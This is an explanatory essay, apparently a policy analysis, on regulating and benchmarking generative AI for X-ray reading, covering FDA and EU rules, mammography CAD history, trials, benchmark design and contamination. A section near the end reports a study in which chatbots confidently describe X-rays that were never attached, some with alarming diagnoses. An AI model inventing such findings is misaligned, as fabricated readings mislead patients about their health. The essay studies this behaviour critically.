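The FDA infers intended use from what a company says, including its labels, advertising and public statements, so disclaimers such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's matter a great deal. MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots currently fall outside the FDA's purview. But a disclaimer doesn't necessarily settle a product's intended use. Elon Musk told people that they could upload X-rays to Grok and get a diagnosis, and the FDA could in principle treat that kind of statement as evidence of intended use.

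Rather perversely, a start-up that claims one narrow use for its chest X-ray tool has to produce evidence for that use, while a company whose chatbot answers questions about any X-ray can avoid that requirement by telling users not to trust the answers. Owens considers chatbots one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health.

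By September 2026, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 medical devices with an AI component, but none was generative, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive.

Several companies are seeking FDA authorization for the first generative AI tool for X-rays. Palmer (2026), in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*, describes products from Cognita and Aidoc, and the company release *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announces another. By contrast, the FDA has already cleared DeepHealth's chest X-ray product, as Imaging Technology News reports in *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026).

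| Product | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| DeepHealth Chest XRay | Detects and locates suspected abnormalities | Cleared, September 2026 |
| Cognita | Drafts chest X-ray reports | Breakthrough designation, March 2026 |
| Aidoc First Read | Drafts chest X-ray reports; designated for four life-threatening findings | Breakthrough designation, June 2026 |
| Harrison.ai draft reporting | Drafts reports from current and earlier images, the patient's history and past reports | Breakthrough designation, November 2026; investigational use only |
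| ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok | Answer any question about any image | Not sold as medical devices |

DeepHealth built its tool on a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. The FDA is therefore willing to clear products that contain such a model, at least when the output is a location on the image and not free text.

A breakthrough designation gives a company more contact with the FDA and a faster review, but not permission to sell its device. Harrison.ai says that only 16% of designated devices have received marketing authorisation. That figure understates a new device's chances, since many of the others must still be under development. Palmer reports that radiology practices already use the Cognita and Aidoc tools in studies that ethics boards have approved. Supporters of waiting can accept this, because the patients have the protections of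 research and somebody is recording the results.

The FDA may change its approach. Its August 2026 discussion paper floats a scheme that combines benchmarks with checks in clinical settings, but the FDA says on its page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the paper is neither guidance nor a change of policy. Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the scheme would grade risk on two scales. One measures how independently a tool acts, from offering information to acting without supervision, and the other measures how bad the consequences of a wrong output would be. A chatbot that told a patient "your lungs are clear" might rank low for independence and very high for consequences.

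The paper also proposes letting makers of foundation models file confidential information with the FDA for device companies to draw on. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), such a file would not authorise the model for any use, and the device company would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness. A start-up therefore couldn't cite GPT-6's reputation as evidence for its own X-ray product.

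Authorisation still requires much less evidence than a trial would provide. Most radiology software reaches the American market by the 510(k) route, in which a company shows, often using stored images, that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A hospital that buys only cleared products may therefore have software that nobody has tested for its effect on patients. Supporters of provisional use can fairly complain of a double standard if others demand a randomised trial of a chatbot but accept a cleared classifier without one. However, the classifier's maker has committed to a particular use, which regulators have reviewed, and must report serious malfunctions. That justifies treating the two differently, but it doesn't make a cleared product clinically validated.

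### European rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also relies on the purpose the manufacturer states, including in its advertising. Software that supplies information for diagnosis is at least class IIa, the second-lowest of four risk classes, and is classed higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. For class IIa and above, an independent organisation called a notified body must check the manufacturer's evidence, which includes a clinical evaluation.

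The EU's AI Act adds a second set of duties for AI products that need a notified body's approval as medical devices. It classes these products as high-risk, so their makers must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to start for medical devices in August 2027, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review explains in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

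The delay in applying the AI Act matters less for X-ray software than it might seem, because the requirement for clinical evidence comes from device law, which the delay does not affect. Applying the delayed rules earlier would not have covered the chatbots either. The Act's duties for companies that make general-purpose models concern matters such as documentation, copyright and, for the most powerful models, large-scale risks, and none requires evidence that the model can read a radiograph.

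A provision of the AI Act could shift the burden of proof to hospitals. An organisation that gives a general-purpose system a new, high-risk purpose takes on the duties of its provider, so a hospital that formally adopted a chatbot for reading X-rays could have to meet obligations that the chatbot's maker had avoided with a disclaimer.

### Mammography software that spread before the evidence

Supporters of waiting have a good example in computer-aided detection (CAD), older software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms. The radiologist reads the image first, then checks the marks before deciding whether to call the woman back. The FDA approved the first system in 1998.

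Early tests of computer-aided detection (CAD) software on stored mammograms were promising. *Potential Contribution of Computer-aided Detection to the Sensitivity of Screening Mammography* (Warren Burhenne et al., 2000) examined earlier mammograms of women later diagnosed with cancer. The software marked 77% of the 115 cancers that radiologists had missed but a panel thought were visible enough to justify a recall. This suggested that radiologists would find many more cancers with the software. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying extra for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for about three-quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

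Two large studies then examined CAD in ordinary practice. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) followed 222,135 women at 43 American centres and compared seven centres before and after they installed CAD. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) compared 495,818 mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it.

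| Study | Measure | Without CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenton and colleagues | Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Fenton and colleagues | Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Lehman and colleagues | Sensitivity | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Lehman and colleagues | Specificity | 91.4% | 91.6% |

In the earlier study, the gain in sensitivity could easily have been due to chance, and the loss of specificity meant about 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 women without cancer. Biopsies rose by about 20%. In the later study, the digital equipment was newer and the radiologists had had years to get used to CAD, but there was still no benefit. Among the 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without, the odds of catching a cancer were roughly half as high with it. Neither study assigned CAD at random, so differences between patients or centres may explain part of these results, but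 a large benefit would probably still have shown up.

CAD did better as a substitute for the second reader in British screening, where two people normally read each mammogram. *Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography* (Gilbert et al., 2008) tested this use. One reader with CAD found 198 of 227 cancers and two readers found 199, but the recall rate was 3.9% with CAD, compared with 3.4% for two readers. Supporters of waiting insist on validation for a defined use because whether CAD works depends on what it is for and what it replaces.

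CAD was far cruder than a modern neural network, and radiologists had to dismiss a great many false marks, so its failure doesn't mean that current models will fail too. CAD marked cancers that radiologists had missed, but it was a mistake to infer that radiologists using it would miss fewer cancers. The same mistake is possible with current models. Nobody could have found it by running CAD on more stored images. And once radiologists were using CAD for most screening mammograms in the Medicare population, a fair comparison group had become much harder to find.

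### What the Swedish trial delivered

The Swedish mammography trial is the best example of what validation can provide. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI, in which software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. In the AI group, one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, with suspicious areas marked for them.

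*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports that screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, with no increase in false alarms. Earlier results from the same trial showed that radiologists had to do 44% fewer readings with AI.

The main outcome was interval cancers, those diagnosed between one screening and the next. They matter because they are usually cancers that screening missed or that grew quickly, whereas a programme can raise its detection rate by finding slow cancers that would never have caused harm. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a 12% drop, but the uncertainty ranged from a 35% drop to an 18% rise. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI as no worse if they could rule out a 20% rise, which they narrowly did. They did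 not establish that AI prevents interval cancers.

A benchmark could have estimated the software's own sensitivity, but not the workload, the false alarms after a radiologist had considered its score, or the cancers that appeared over the next two years. The trial is still not evidence for a chatbot, because its AI was a specialised mammography program, not a language model. It also does not support Katz's proposal, because at least one radiologist read every image.

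The Swedish trial also complicates the case for waiting, because the software's maker had been selling it for years before the results came out. If every hospital had refused to use it until a trial proved its value, the trial's designers might have had less experience to draw on. On a strict version of the position, those early buyers were wrong to use the software at all, while on a milder version they should have used it under study conditions, as the Swedish clinics did.

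### Whether the model will be obsolete first

Recruitment for the Swedish trial began in April 2021, nearly five years before the full results. A general-purpose model rarely stays current for even one year. If every new version needs its own trial, no version will ever qualify.

Clinical trials take longer for mammography than they would for most radiographs. The Swedish researchers had to wait two years after each screening to count interval cancers. A missed wrist fracture or pneumonia is usually discovered within days or weeks, so a trial on either could finish much faster. Trials on rare findings would still need many patients.

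Regulators already have a way to handle some updates. In a predetermined change control plan, the maker lists the changes it expects to make, the tests each new version must pass and the risks involved. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the maker can then release updates that follow it without a new application. This suits a company that retrains its own classifier on more X-rays, but it works much less well for a product built on another company's chatbot, because the maker may not know what the next model will be like or when it will come out. The ACR's draft asks makers to warn customers before releasing a new version, which would at least let hospitals repeat their own tests.

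Another reply is that a trial can test a workflow instead of a particular version of a model. The Swedish trial compared two ways of organising screening, and its result should hold for later software that ranks mammograms at least as well. That is a reasonable assumption for a tool with one numerical output. But a new version of a model that writes text could be more accurate and also more persuasive when it is wrong, so radiologists might check its output less carefully. A trial of the old version can't show whether this happens, although a smaller study of how people use the new one might.

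Breadth is harder to deal with than speed. A report-drafting model can mention thousands of findings, and Louis Blankemeier, Cognita's chief executive, told Palmer that testing each one "would be infeasible". But a company can narrow its claim. Aidoc's designation covers First Read's detection and description of four life-threatening findings, which are few enough to test. A general-purpose model could go through the same process one use at a time, but its maker would have to choose to do this, because it can currently sell the model without it.

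The remaining reply is to accept a tool on less evidence and monitor it closely afterwards. The FDA's discussion paper raises this possibility, with monitoring through repeated benchmarks and clinicians' reviews of sample output. Lenz, a regulatory specialist, notes that the FDA's device centre has suggested similar trade-offs before but has been reluctant to make them. The agency is already trying something similar in its TEMPO pilot. MedTech Dive reports that the pilot lets companies collect real-world data while exempt from premarket authorisation. The ACR's Assess-AI registry tracks how AI tools perform in real practices.

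Monitoring depends on someone learning the correct reading. A hospital can compare a model's reading with the radiologist's final report, but nobody can make that comparison when a patient uploads an X-ray at home, believes the model's answer and never sees a doctor.

### What waiting costs

Delay can harm patients too. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) cites a Neiman Health Policy Institute finding that the time to interpret outpatient scans in the United States more than doubled between 2014 and 2023. Harrison.ai cites the same institute as finding that the time roughly doubled for Medicare outpatients between 2022 and 2024 alone. These figures come from the ACR's research affiliate, although companies with products to sell often cite them. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists' 2024 workforce census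 reported a 29% shortage of radiologists. These figures don't measure how many patients were harmed, which depends on whether the late reports were for routine follow-ups or undiagnosed cancers.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that rules poorly calibrated "in either direction" risk delaying access to useful tools. Even a business lobby, then, sees a danger in rules that are too loose.

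A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let *q* be the chance that a tool helps patients, *G* the yearly gain if it does and *H* the yearly harm if it doesn't. Validation would take *d* years, and a harmful tool adopted without it would stay in use for *T* years before anyone stopped it. If validation gives the right answer, adopting now is better than waiting only when:

*q* × *d* × *G* > (1 − *q*) × *T* × *H*

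Suppose a helpful tool does as much good each year as a harmful one does damage, and validation takes five years, as in Sweden. For computer-aided detection (CAD), 13 years passed between Medicare's extra payments and the study by Lehman and colleagues. If a harmful tool stayed in use that long (*T* = 13), adopting now would make sense only if the chance that the tool helps were above 72%. If a hospital would notice the harm and stop within a year, the threshold would fall to about 17%. If validation took one year but a harmful tool still stayed in use for 13, the threshold would be 93%.

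The case for waiting is strongest when trials are quick and the tool would be hard to withdraw. It is weaker when a hospital can monitor the tool properly and is prepared to switch it off, or when the harm is small compared with the gain, as it might be in a clinic where nobody else will read the X-ray. In a hospital with radiologists on duty, a wrong reading from the tool can displace a right one, and the harm could easily be larger than the gain.

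## The case for using benchmarks as a filter before trials

Supporters of filtering would drop models that fail a sound benchmark and move those that pass to the next stage of evidence, such as a silent trial, without letting anyone rely on their readings yet. Trials are slow and expensive, so it makes sense to save them for models that can at least read stored images.

### Why a fail is stronger evidence than a pass

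For a reading to help a patient, the model has to interpret the image correctly, the user has to supply the right image and question, and somebody has to act sensibly on the answer. A benchmark mostly tests the first of these. Good input and sensible follow-up can do little to make up for a model that misreads the image, though a correct reading may still fail to help if either is missing.

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, argue this for medical language models in general. They divide the assumptions behind a score into two types. Task assumptions are about the conversation, for example that patients describe their problems as clearly as the doctors who wrote the test questions. A better benchmark can test these. Outcome assumptions are about what people do with the answer, which stored questions can't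 reveal. As an illustration, they reanalysed a randomised trial in which people consulted chatbots about medical problems, without images:

| How the chatbot received the case | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Complete description written by doctors | 95% |
| Single message written by patients | 83% |
| Back-and-forth conversation | 64% |
| Real users, who made the final decision themselves | 34% |

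By this estimate, a better benchmark could have revealed about half of the 61-point drop. The drop for X-rays might be larger or smaller, since this was one trial about written symptoms.

Small test sets also make it easier to reject a model than to show that it is good enough. Suppose a hospital wants a model that finds at least 95% of cases of a rare condition, and the benchmark contains eight cases. A model that met this standard would miss three or more of them only about 6 times in 1,000, so a model that misses three can be rejected. But finding all eight is weak evidence that a model meets the standard, because a model that finds only 70% of cases would do so about 6% of the time. To show at least 95% sensitivity with 95% confidence, a model would have to find 59 cases without missing any.

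Failing a benchmark is a reason to reject a model only if the benchmark is no harder than the clinical work the model would do. Datta and colleagues chose 50 difficult scans, and a model could do badly on those while reading ordinary wrist fractures well. *MC-CXR* (2026), a chest X-ray benchmark, deliberately supplies misleading clinical information to see whether it leads the model into error. Its developers warn against calling a model clinically safe *or unsafe* on the basis of the score. The warning is sensible for a stress test, but it means that such a benchmark makes a poor filter. A benchmark whose questions a model can answer without the image is also a poor filter, since a model that can't read X-rays may pass it.

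A failed benchmark also counts only against the use it tested. AuntMinnie's *VLMs miss most lung nodules on chest x-rays* reports an August 2026 study of six models on 247 chest X-rays, 154 of which showed a CT-confirmed nodule. A model that misses most nodules is unfit for ruling out lung cancer, but it might still be able to check whether a patient was positioned correctly. The six included small models such as GPT-4o mini, so the result is a poor reason to reject the much stronger general-purpose models now on sale.

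### How RSNA built its chest X-ray set

RSNA, the radiology society, hosts a benchmark that could serve as a filter. Wei, Flanders and colleagues (2026), in *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease*, say that robust benchmarking will become essential as patients and clinicians accept these models before formal clinical validation. They built the set in seven steps:

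1. A committee of radiologists and data scientists chose 12 findings, including an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs and a collapsed lung.
2. The team obtained 13,735 chest X-ray studies with their reports from an imaging registry, which had not released them before.
3. GPT-4o extracted the abnormal findings from each report, and a smaller language model matched them to the 12 labels. Both worked from text alone.
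4. The team sampled 1,000 studies with at least one label each. Seven hundred of them had two or more.
5. Seventeen chest radiologists from ten institutions in four countries reviewed the labels, with three radiologists for each study. They saw the images and the AI's suggested labels but not the original report, and chose "agree all", "agree mostly" or "disagree".
6. The team kept the 381 studies for which at least two of the three radiologists chose "agree all".
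7. From these it took all 123 studies with a less common finding, then the 77 others with the most labels. It published 100 of the resulting 200 and held back the other 100, which only RSNA uses to test models.

Selecting cases that readers agree on makes the set easier. Radiologists were instructed to choose "agree mostly" when a label was plausible but the finding was subtle, such as a faint nodule, so step 6 will have removed many such images. Most of the remaining findings are ones the original radiologist reported and at least two others could see.

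The same step removed some images with clear answers. If all three radiologists noticed an obvious mass that the AI had left off its list, the study was excluded. The radiologists did not use "agree mostly" and "disagree" consistently and did not always explain their choice, so it is hard to tell how many of the 619 rejected studies were ambiguous and how many had bad labels. Wei and colleagues argue that difficult images are valuable because they reveal a model's limits, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that discards the most disputed images.

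Step 7 then makes the set harder by favouring rare findings and patients with several abnormalities at once. The 200 studies are therefore unusually complicated but fairly unambiguous. Nobody has measured whether they are harder or easier overall than a hospital's normal workload.

Clear cases are an advantage in a filter. A model that misses a collapsed lung that three or four radiologists could see is probably wrong, whereas one that doesn't report a disputed shadow may be right. Passing is less informative, because clinical practice also includes disputed cases. Radiologists agreed least about airspace opacity, the hazy white areas that pneumonia and many other conditions produce, which is also the most common finding in the set. Their agreement on it was 0.48, compared with 0.81 for hiatal hernia, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

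The set has gaps that limit its use as a filter. It contains no normal studies, so testers can't use it to measure how often a model reports disease in a healthy person. Some findings, such as hiatal hernia, appear in fewer than ten cases. Of the 200 studies, 169 come from hospital inpatients, who are generally sicker than people who upload an X-ray from home.

The radiologists also saw the AI's labels before making up their own minds, which may have made them more likely to agree. RSNA Benchmarks' *Publications* (2026) describes the result as having "at least three independent confirmations per study", but the published method required only two full agreements. In *Our Mission*, RSNA Benchmarks promises datasets that represent real clinical populations. The 200-study set doesn't do that, and isn't meant to, but RSNA Benchmarks plans a multi-centre chest X-ray benchmark that would cover a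 range of chest disease.

### ReXrank's 10,000 private studies

ReXrank, a public leaderboard for models that write chest X-ray reports, uses a much larger collection with less checking. Its private test set, supplied by the company Gradient Health, contains 10,000 studies of 7,004 patients from 67 medical sites in the United States (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024, *ReXrank*). Software scores the models' reports against the original reports, which serve as the reference standard.

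In *Automated Chest X-ray Report Generation Remains Unsolved*, Zhang, Acosta and colleagues (2025) tested 24 models on the same set of chest X-rays. The best score for writing reports without a significant error was 92% on normal studies and 43% on abnormal ones. They concluded that the models weren't ready to report on their own but showed promise for drafting reports that a radiologist checks.

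Some of those errors may not be real. The original reports often compare the X-ray with an earlier one that the model never received, and a reasonable reading can differ from what one radiologist wrote. But these problems affect normal studies too, so they probably don't explain the whole gap.

ReXrank's rankings varied a great deal between hospitals. MedVersa, which had the best overall score, came first at several sites and between 17th and 20th at three others. The rankings of the models at the very top and bottom varied less. The top five overall scores ranged only from 0.471 to 0.475, while the worst model scored 0.326. These results support using ReXrank to reject the weakest models, but not to choose the best one for a particular hospital.

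The only general-purpose model among the 24, a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, came 22nd. The challenge ended in March 2025, so its results are out of date for judging current chatbots.

### Public and private test sets

A public test set lets anyone look for wrong labels, repeat a result or point out that the cases are too easy. But once the images and answers are online, they can end up in a model's training data. The model may then get a question right because it has already seen the answer, a problem called contamination.

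Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, looked for signs that downloadable models had trained on benchmark data. One of their tests uses question order. Order should make no difference to how well a model predicts the questions and answers unless it trained on the published file, in which case it may predict them better in the published order. On a public copy of the OmniMedVQA benchmark, all five medical and general models they tested showed this pattern, but an older model with no medical training did not. On VQA-RAD, another public benchmark, they found no sign of contamination in any of the four models they tested.

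Tests for contamination can also easily produce false positives. In SLAKE, a third benchmark, up to a fifth of the images closely matched figures from published medical papers. When Xu and colleagues looked at the 20 images that their stricter test flagged, they found similar views of different patients, with at most one possible duplicate. Two popular detection methods also flagged the older model, which is very unlikely to have been trained on medical benchmarks, so neither method is reliable alone. The audit found some evidence of exposure, but it didn't establish how many points any model gained from it.

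A model can also have an unfair advantage without any leak. The ReXrank results include two versions of a report-writing model, CvT2DistilGPT2, one trained on the public collection MIMIC-CXR and the other on the public collection IU X-ray. The scores below measure similarity to the original reports, and higher is better:

| Test set | Version trained on MIMIC-CXR | Version trained on IU X-ray |
|---|---|---|
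| MIMIC-CXR (public) | 0.719 | 0.613 |
| IU X-ray (public) | 1.126 | 1.283 |
| ReXrank's private set | 0.866 | 0.839 |

Each version scored higher than the other on test images from the collection it was trained on, and the two did about equally well on the private set. Someone who saw only one of the public results would have thought one version was clearly better.

Keeping a test set private also has drawbacks. Outsiders can't check the labels in ReXrank's private set and have to trust that its owners chose the cases fairly. It is also hard to keep a set private while testing commercial chatbots, because testers normally have to send the images to the company's servers. Whether the images stay out of training then depends on the company's terms and whether the company follows them.

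RSNA's split into public and hidden halves is a compromise. Anyone can inspect the public half to see what the hidden half is like, and RSNA can compare a model's scores on the two. A much higher score on the public half would suggest contamination. But each half has only 100 studies, so if a model gets about 70% right, the gap would have to be around 13 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

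If a model may have seen the test data during training, a pass is less convincing, but a fail still counts because seeing the answers in advance can hardly lower its score. The X-rays in the lung nodule study come from a public database, so the models may have trained on them, yet they still missed most of the nodules. A public set is therefore often good enough for rejecting a model, but a private or newly collected set is much better for deciding which models deserve a trial. In *Rethinking radiology AI benchmarks*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), two of whom helped lead the RSNA project, ask benchmark developers to record when they released their data and to check whether models have already seen it.

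### A staged scheme from South Africa

In July 2025, about 70 clinicians and data scientists met in South Africa for two days to answer the question "Can we deploy MedGemma for chest X-ray reporting in South Africa?" *R.A.I.S.E*, by Adendorff, Lourens and colleagues, reports that several models, including MedGemma, did poorly on basic radiology tasks with locally relevant cases. The organisers stopped testing for fully autonomous diagnosis and designed a scheme that lets radiologists hand over small tasks in order of risk. The model answers each question with a yes or no, a confidence level and a short justification.

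| Level | Task | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Identify the type of image | Is this a chest or a pelvis X-ray? |
| 1 | Check image quality | Is the exposure appropriate? |
| 2 | Make low-impact observations | Is there fluid around the lungs? |
| 3 | Interpret findings | Is there evidence of active tuberculosis? |
| 4 | Suggest a diagnosis | Is tuberculosis the most probable diagnosis? |

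Radiologists test a model on local cases at each level and switch on the next level only when they are satisfied with its answers. A cautious department could stop at level 1 and use the model only to send blurred images back for a retake.

Adendorff and colleagues demonstrate this with Claude and a single chest X-ray whose original report raised serious concern about tuberculosis. Claude reported 92% confidence in an abnormality in the upper right lung and 78% confidence that tuberculosis was the most likely diagnosis. The original report placed the abnormality in the left lung. A radiologist who reviewed the case saw no tuberculosis, only changes from past surgery on the left side. The radiologist accepted Claude's work at level 2 and rejected it at levels 3 and 4. One case can't establish how good Claude is, particularly when the two human readings also conflict, but it shows how a model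 can qualify for some tasks and not others.

The scheme also sets numerical go/no-go thresholds for individual scans. The software multiplies the model's confidence in each answer by a weight the radiologist chose, then adds the results. A scan that scores 85 or more goes to immediate review, one that scores 70 to 84 goes to standard review, and one that scores below 70 "may safely be screened out". In the published example, the model is 98% confident about the exposure (weight 0.20), 85% about whether the abnormal areas are widespread (0.25) and 78% about tuberculosis (0.45). The total is 75.95, although the paper gives 74.75 because of an arithmetic error. Either score means standard review.

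This formula has a serious problem because, as published, it ignores whether the answer is yes or no. If the model were 98% confident that a patient did *not* have tuberculosis, and equally confident of its other answers, the scan would score 88.2 and go to the front of the queue. If its confidence about tuberculosis in the published example fell to 60%, the score would be 67.85, and the scheme would let staff screen out a patient the model was unsure about. Adendorff and colleagues acknowledge that a model's stated confidence is often unreliable and present the scheme as a concept that still needs proper testing.

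Adding up scores is also risky because a strong result on something trivial can make up for a weak one on something vital. The staged scheme for pathology laboratories proposed in *High Time for Pathology AI* avoids this by requiring a tool to meet every critical requirement, however well it scores elsewhere. A filter for X-ray models could work the same way, with a separate minimum score for each dangerous finding. Lin and colleagues also want benchmarks to include minimum requirements for severe conditions.

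### Matching the evidence to the use

A supporter of filtering doesn't have to demand the same evidence for everything. What a model needs to show depends mainly on who would catch its mistakes. One way to set the requirements for four common uses would be:

| Use | Who can catch a wrong reading | Benchmark result that rules the model out | Evidence still needed after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching with solved cases | The teacher, who has the answer | Frequent errors on clear cases | A teacher's check of the explanations |
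| Second look after a clinician's own reading | The clinician | Few useful finds, or too many false alarms | A study of clinicians with and without the model |
| Draft report | The radiologist who signs it | Frequent significant errors on abnormal studies | A silent trial on local cases, then a study of how well and how fast radiologists correct the drafts |
| Unsupervised reading | Possibly nobody | Any missed minimum for a dangerous finding | A prospective trial that follows patients, then monitoring |

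The risks of a second look are easy to underestimate because the clinician has already read the image. Computer-aided detection for mammograms worked this way and brought no clear benefit in ordinary practice.

A hospital can collect some of this evidence without much risk. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a silent trial of chest X-ray software in Britain's National Health Service. The team used the results to adjust the software's settings and prepare its safety documents. A general-purpose model that passed a benchmark could be tested the same way, if the hospital were allowed to send it patients' images.

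### Objections from both sides

Supporters of waiting worry that companies will advertise a pass as approval. Some benchmark developers encourage this. *MedBench v4* (2025), which presents a Chinese medical benchmark, suggests that hospital administrators and regulators can use its results to "objectively assess AI models' readiness for deployment". *Measuring What Matters* (2026) warns that high scores give a false sense of that readiness. A hospital that has seen a model pass an official-sounding test may also feel less need to pay for a trial.

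Supporters of filtering can reply that it matters how testers report results. Testers could publish a list of models that failed for a particular use and describe the others as eligible for further testing, without ranking them. Raman and colleagues propose attaching a "BenchmarkCard" to each benchmark that lists who wrote the questions, whether the model's answer counts as the final decision and what outcome the score measures. A hospital could then check which of these assumptions hold for its own patients. RSNA runs the tests on its hidden half itself, so it could require companies to accept conditions on how they quote the results. A company could still run the public half and advertise its own score.

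Supporters of provisional use have the opposite worry, that a filter will reject models that would be better than no reader at all. The net-benefit formula given earlier shows that this could easily happen. Suppose 10% of patients have the disease, the model has a specificity of 90%, and a false alarm does a twentieth as much harm as a correct detection does good. The sensitivity at which the model starts to do more good than harm then depends on how harmful false reassurance is:

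| Harm of falsely reassuring a patient with the disease | Sensitivity needed |
|---|---|
| None, because nobody else would read the X-ray | 4.5% |
| Equal to the benefit of a correct detection | 52% |
| Five times the benefit of a correct detection | 84% |

A model that finds 60% of cases would fail a filter designed for a city hospital, but it might do a lot of good in a clinic with no one to read radiographs. Pass marks could reasonably differ by setting, but somebody would first have to estimate the harms and benefits in each one, and a wrong estimate could let through a dangerous model or block a useful one. A low pass mark is also hard to defend if the clinic could get a purpose-built classifier that does better.

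A company whose model is rejected can submit its next version within months, and testing it on stored images takes days. But repeated attempts give weak models more chances to pass by luck. If a model that ought to fail has a 5% chance of passing, and a company submits 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. Testers can reduce this risk by testing any passing model again on new cases before a hospital pays for a trial.

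## Whether benchmark scores show that a model uses the image

A benchmark score is useful as a filter, or as a reason for trust, only if the model needed the X-ray to get it. A model can use either the image or the wording to answer a multiple-choice question, and a correct answer earns the same mark either way. The simplest check is a text-only baseline, which is the model's score on the same questions without the images.

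### Descriptions of images that nobody sent

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic 200 questions that each refer to an image, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", with no image attached. The sensible reply is to ask for the image, but every model they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described the missing image without expressing any doubt in more than 60% of cases on average. They call this the mirage effect. GPT-5, for example, wrote a normal report for a chest X-ray that did not exist, with separate comments on the heart, lungs and blood vessels. A routine instruction to rely on the visual evidence made the effect more common, raising its rate to 90% to 100% in most models.

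The invented images often showed disease. The team asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose an image that the prompt falsely listed as attached, 200 times for each of five types of image. "Normal" and refusals were among the most common single results, but diagnoses of disease together outnumbered them, and some, such as heart attack and melanoma, would call for urgent action. A patient whose upload fails could therefore get an alarming diagnosis based on no image at all. The models flagged a missing image more often in the consumer apps than through the developer interfaces, but a line stating that there was one attachment removed this advantage.

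A model that invents an image when given none may still use a real one. Asadi and colleagues therefore also measured how much images add to benchmark scores. They gave four models the questions from six benchmarks, with and without the images, and divided the accuracy without images by the accuracy with them to get what they call the mirage score. Without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. The figure for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones towards the top.

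Some of that is guessing. In this test, VQA-RAD, the radiology benchmark among the six, consists of yes-or-no questions, so random guessing would get half of them right. A model that scored 75% with images and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of 67%, even if it had used every image.

A high mirage score also doesn't mean that a model ignored the images when it had them. Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, point out that a model can give the same answer with and without an image because its prior expectation happened to be right. They used an index that measures, for each question, how much the wording gives away:

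log P(correct answer | question, no image) − log P(correct answer | "What is the answer?", no image)

If a model assigns the correct option a probability of 0.5 when given only the options, and 0.8 when also given the question, the index is log(0.8/0.5), or about 0.47. On VQA-RAD, MedGemma's confident correct answers tended to be on questions with a higher index (AUC 0.677, where 0.5 would mean no relationship). The wording clearly helped, but it fell far short of fully explaining which questions the model got right.

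### The text-only model that won on ReXVQA

ReXVQA consists of multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o wrote from chest X-ray reports. About 36% of the questions ask whether a finding is present, a similar share ask what is absent, and 21% ask for a diagnosis. Pal and colleagues tested eight models on it. MedGemma scored highest, at 83.2%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro, the only large commercial model tested, scored 63.3%. They also gave 200 cases to three radiology residents, who scored 65.7%, 69.7% and 77.3%. MedGemma scored 83.8% on the same cases. Pal and colleagues present this as the first time AI had consistently exceeded experts at reading chest X-rays.

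Asadi and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5, a small language model with 3 billion parameters that cannot accept images, on 100,000 of ReXVQA's public training questions with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat every frontier model in the comparison and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. It also wrote explanations that referred to features of the X-rays, and some of these explanations were indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

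The wording of the questions must therefore reveal a lot about the answers. One plausible reason is that GPT-4o had the report when it wrote the four options, so the correct option may differ from the others in length, detail or how common the finding is. Pal and colleagues tried to exclude questions that an internet search could answer, but that would not remove those differences.

The small model was trained on 100,000 questions of the same kind, an advantage the others presumably lacked. Its higher score doesn't show that MedGemma or Gemini used the same patterns, and the "radiologists" it outscored were still in training. But a model can score 83% on ReXVQA without seeing any X-rays, so neither that score nor MedGemma's lead over the residents can still count as evidence that a model reads them.

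### Guessing compared with answering as if the image were there

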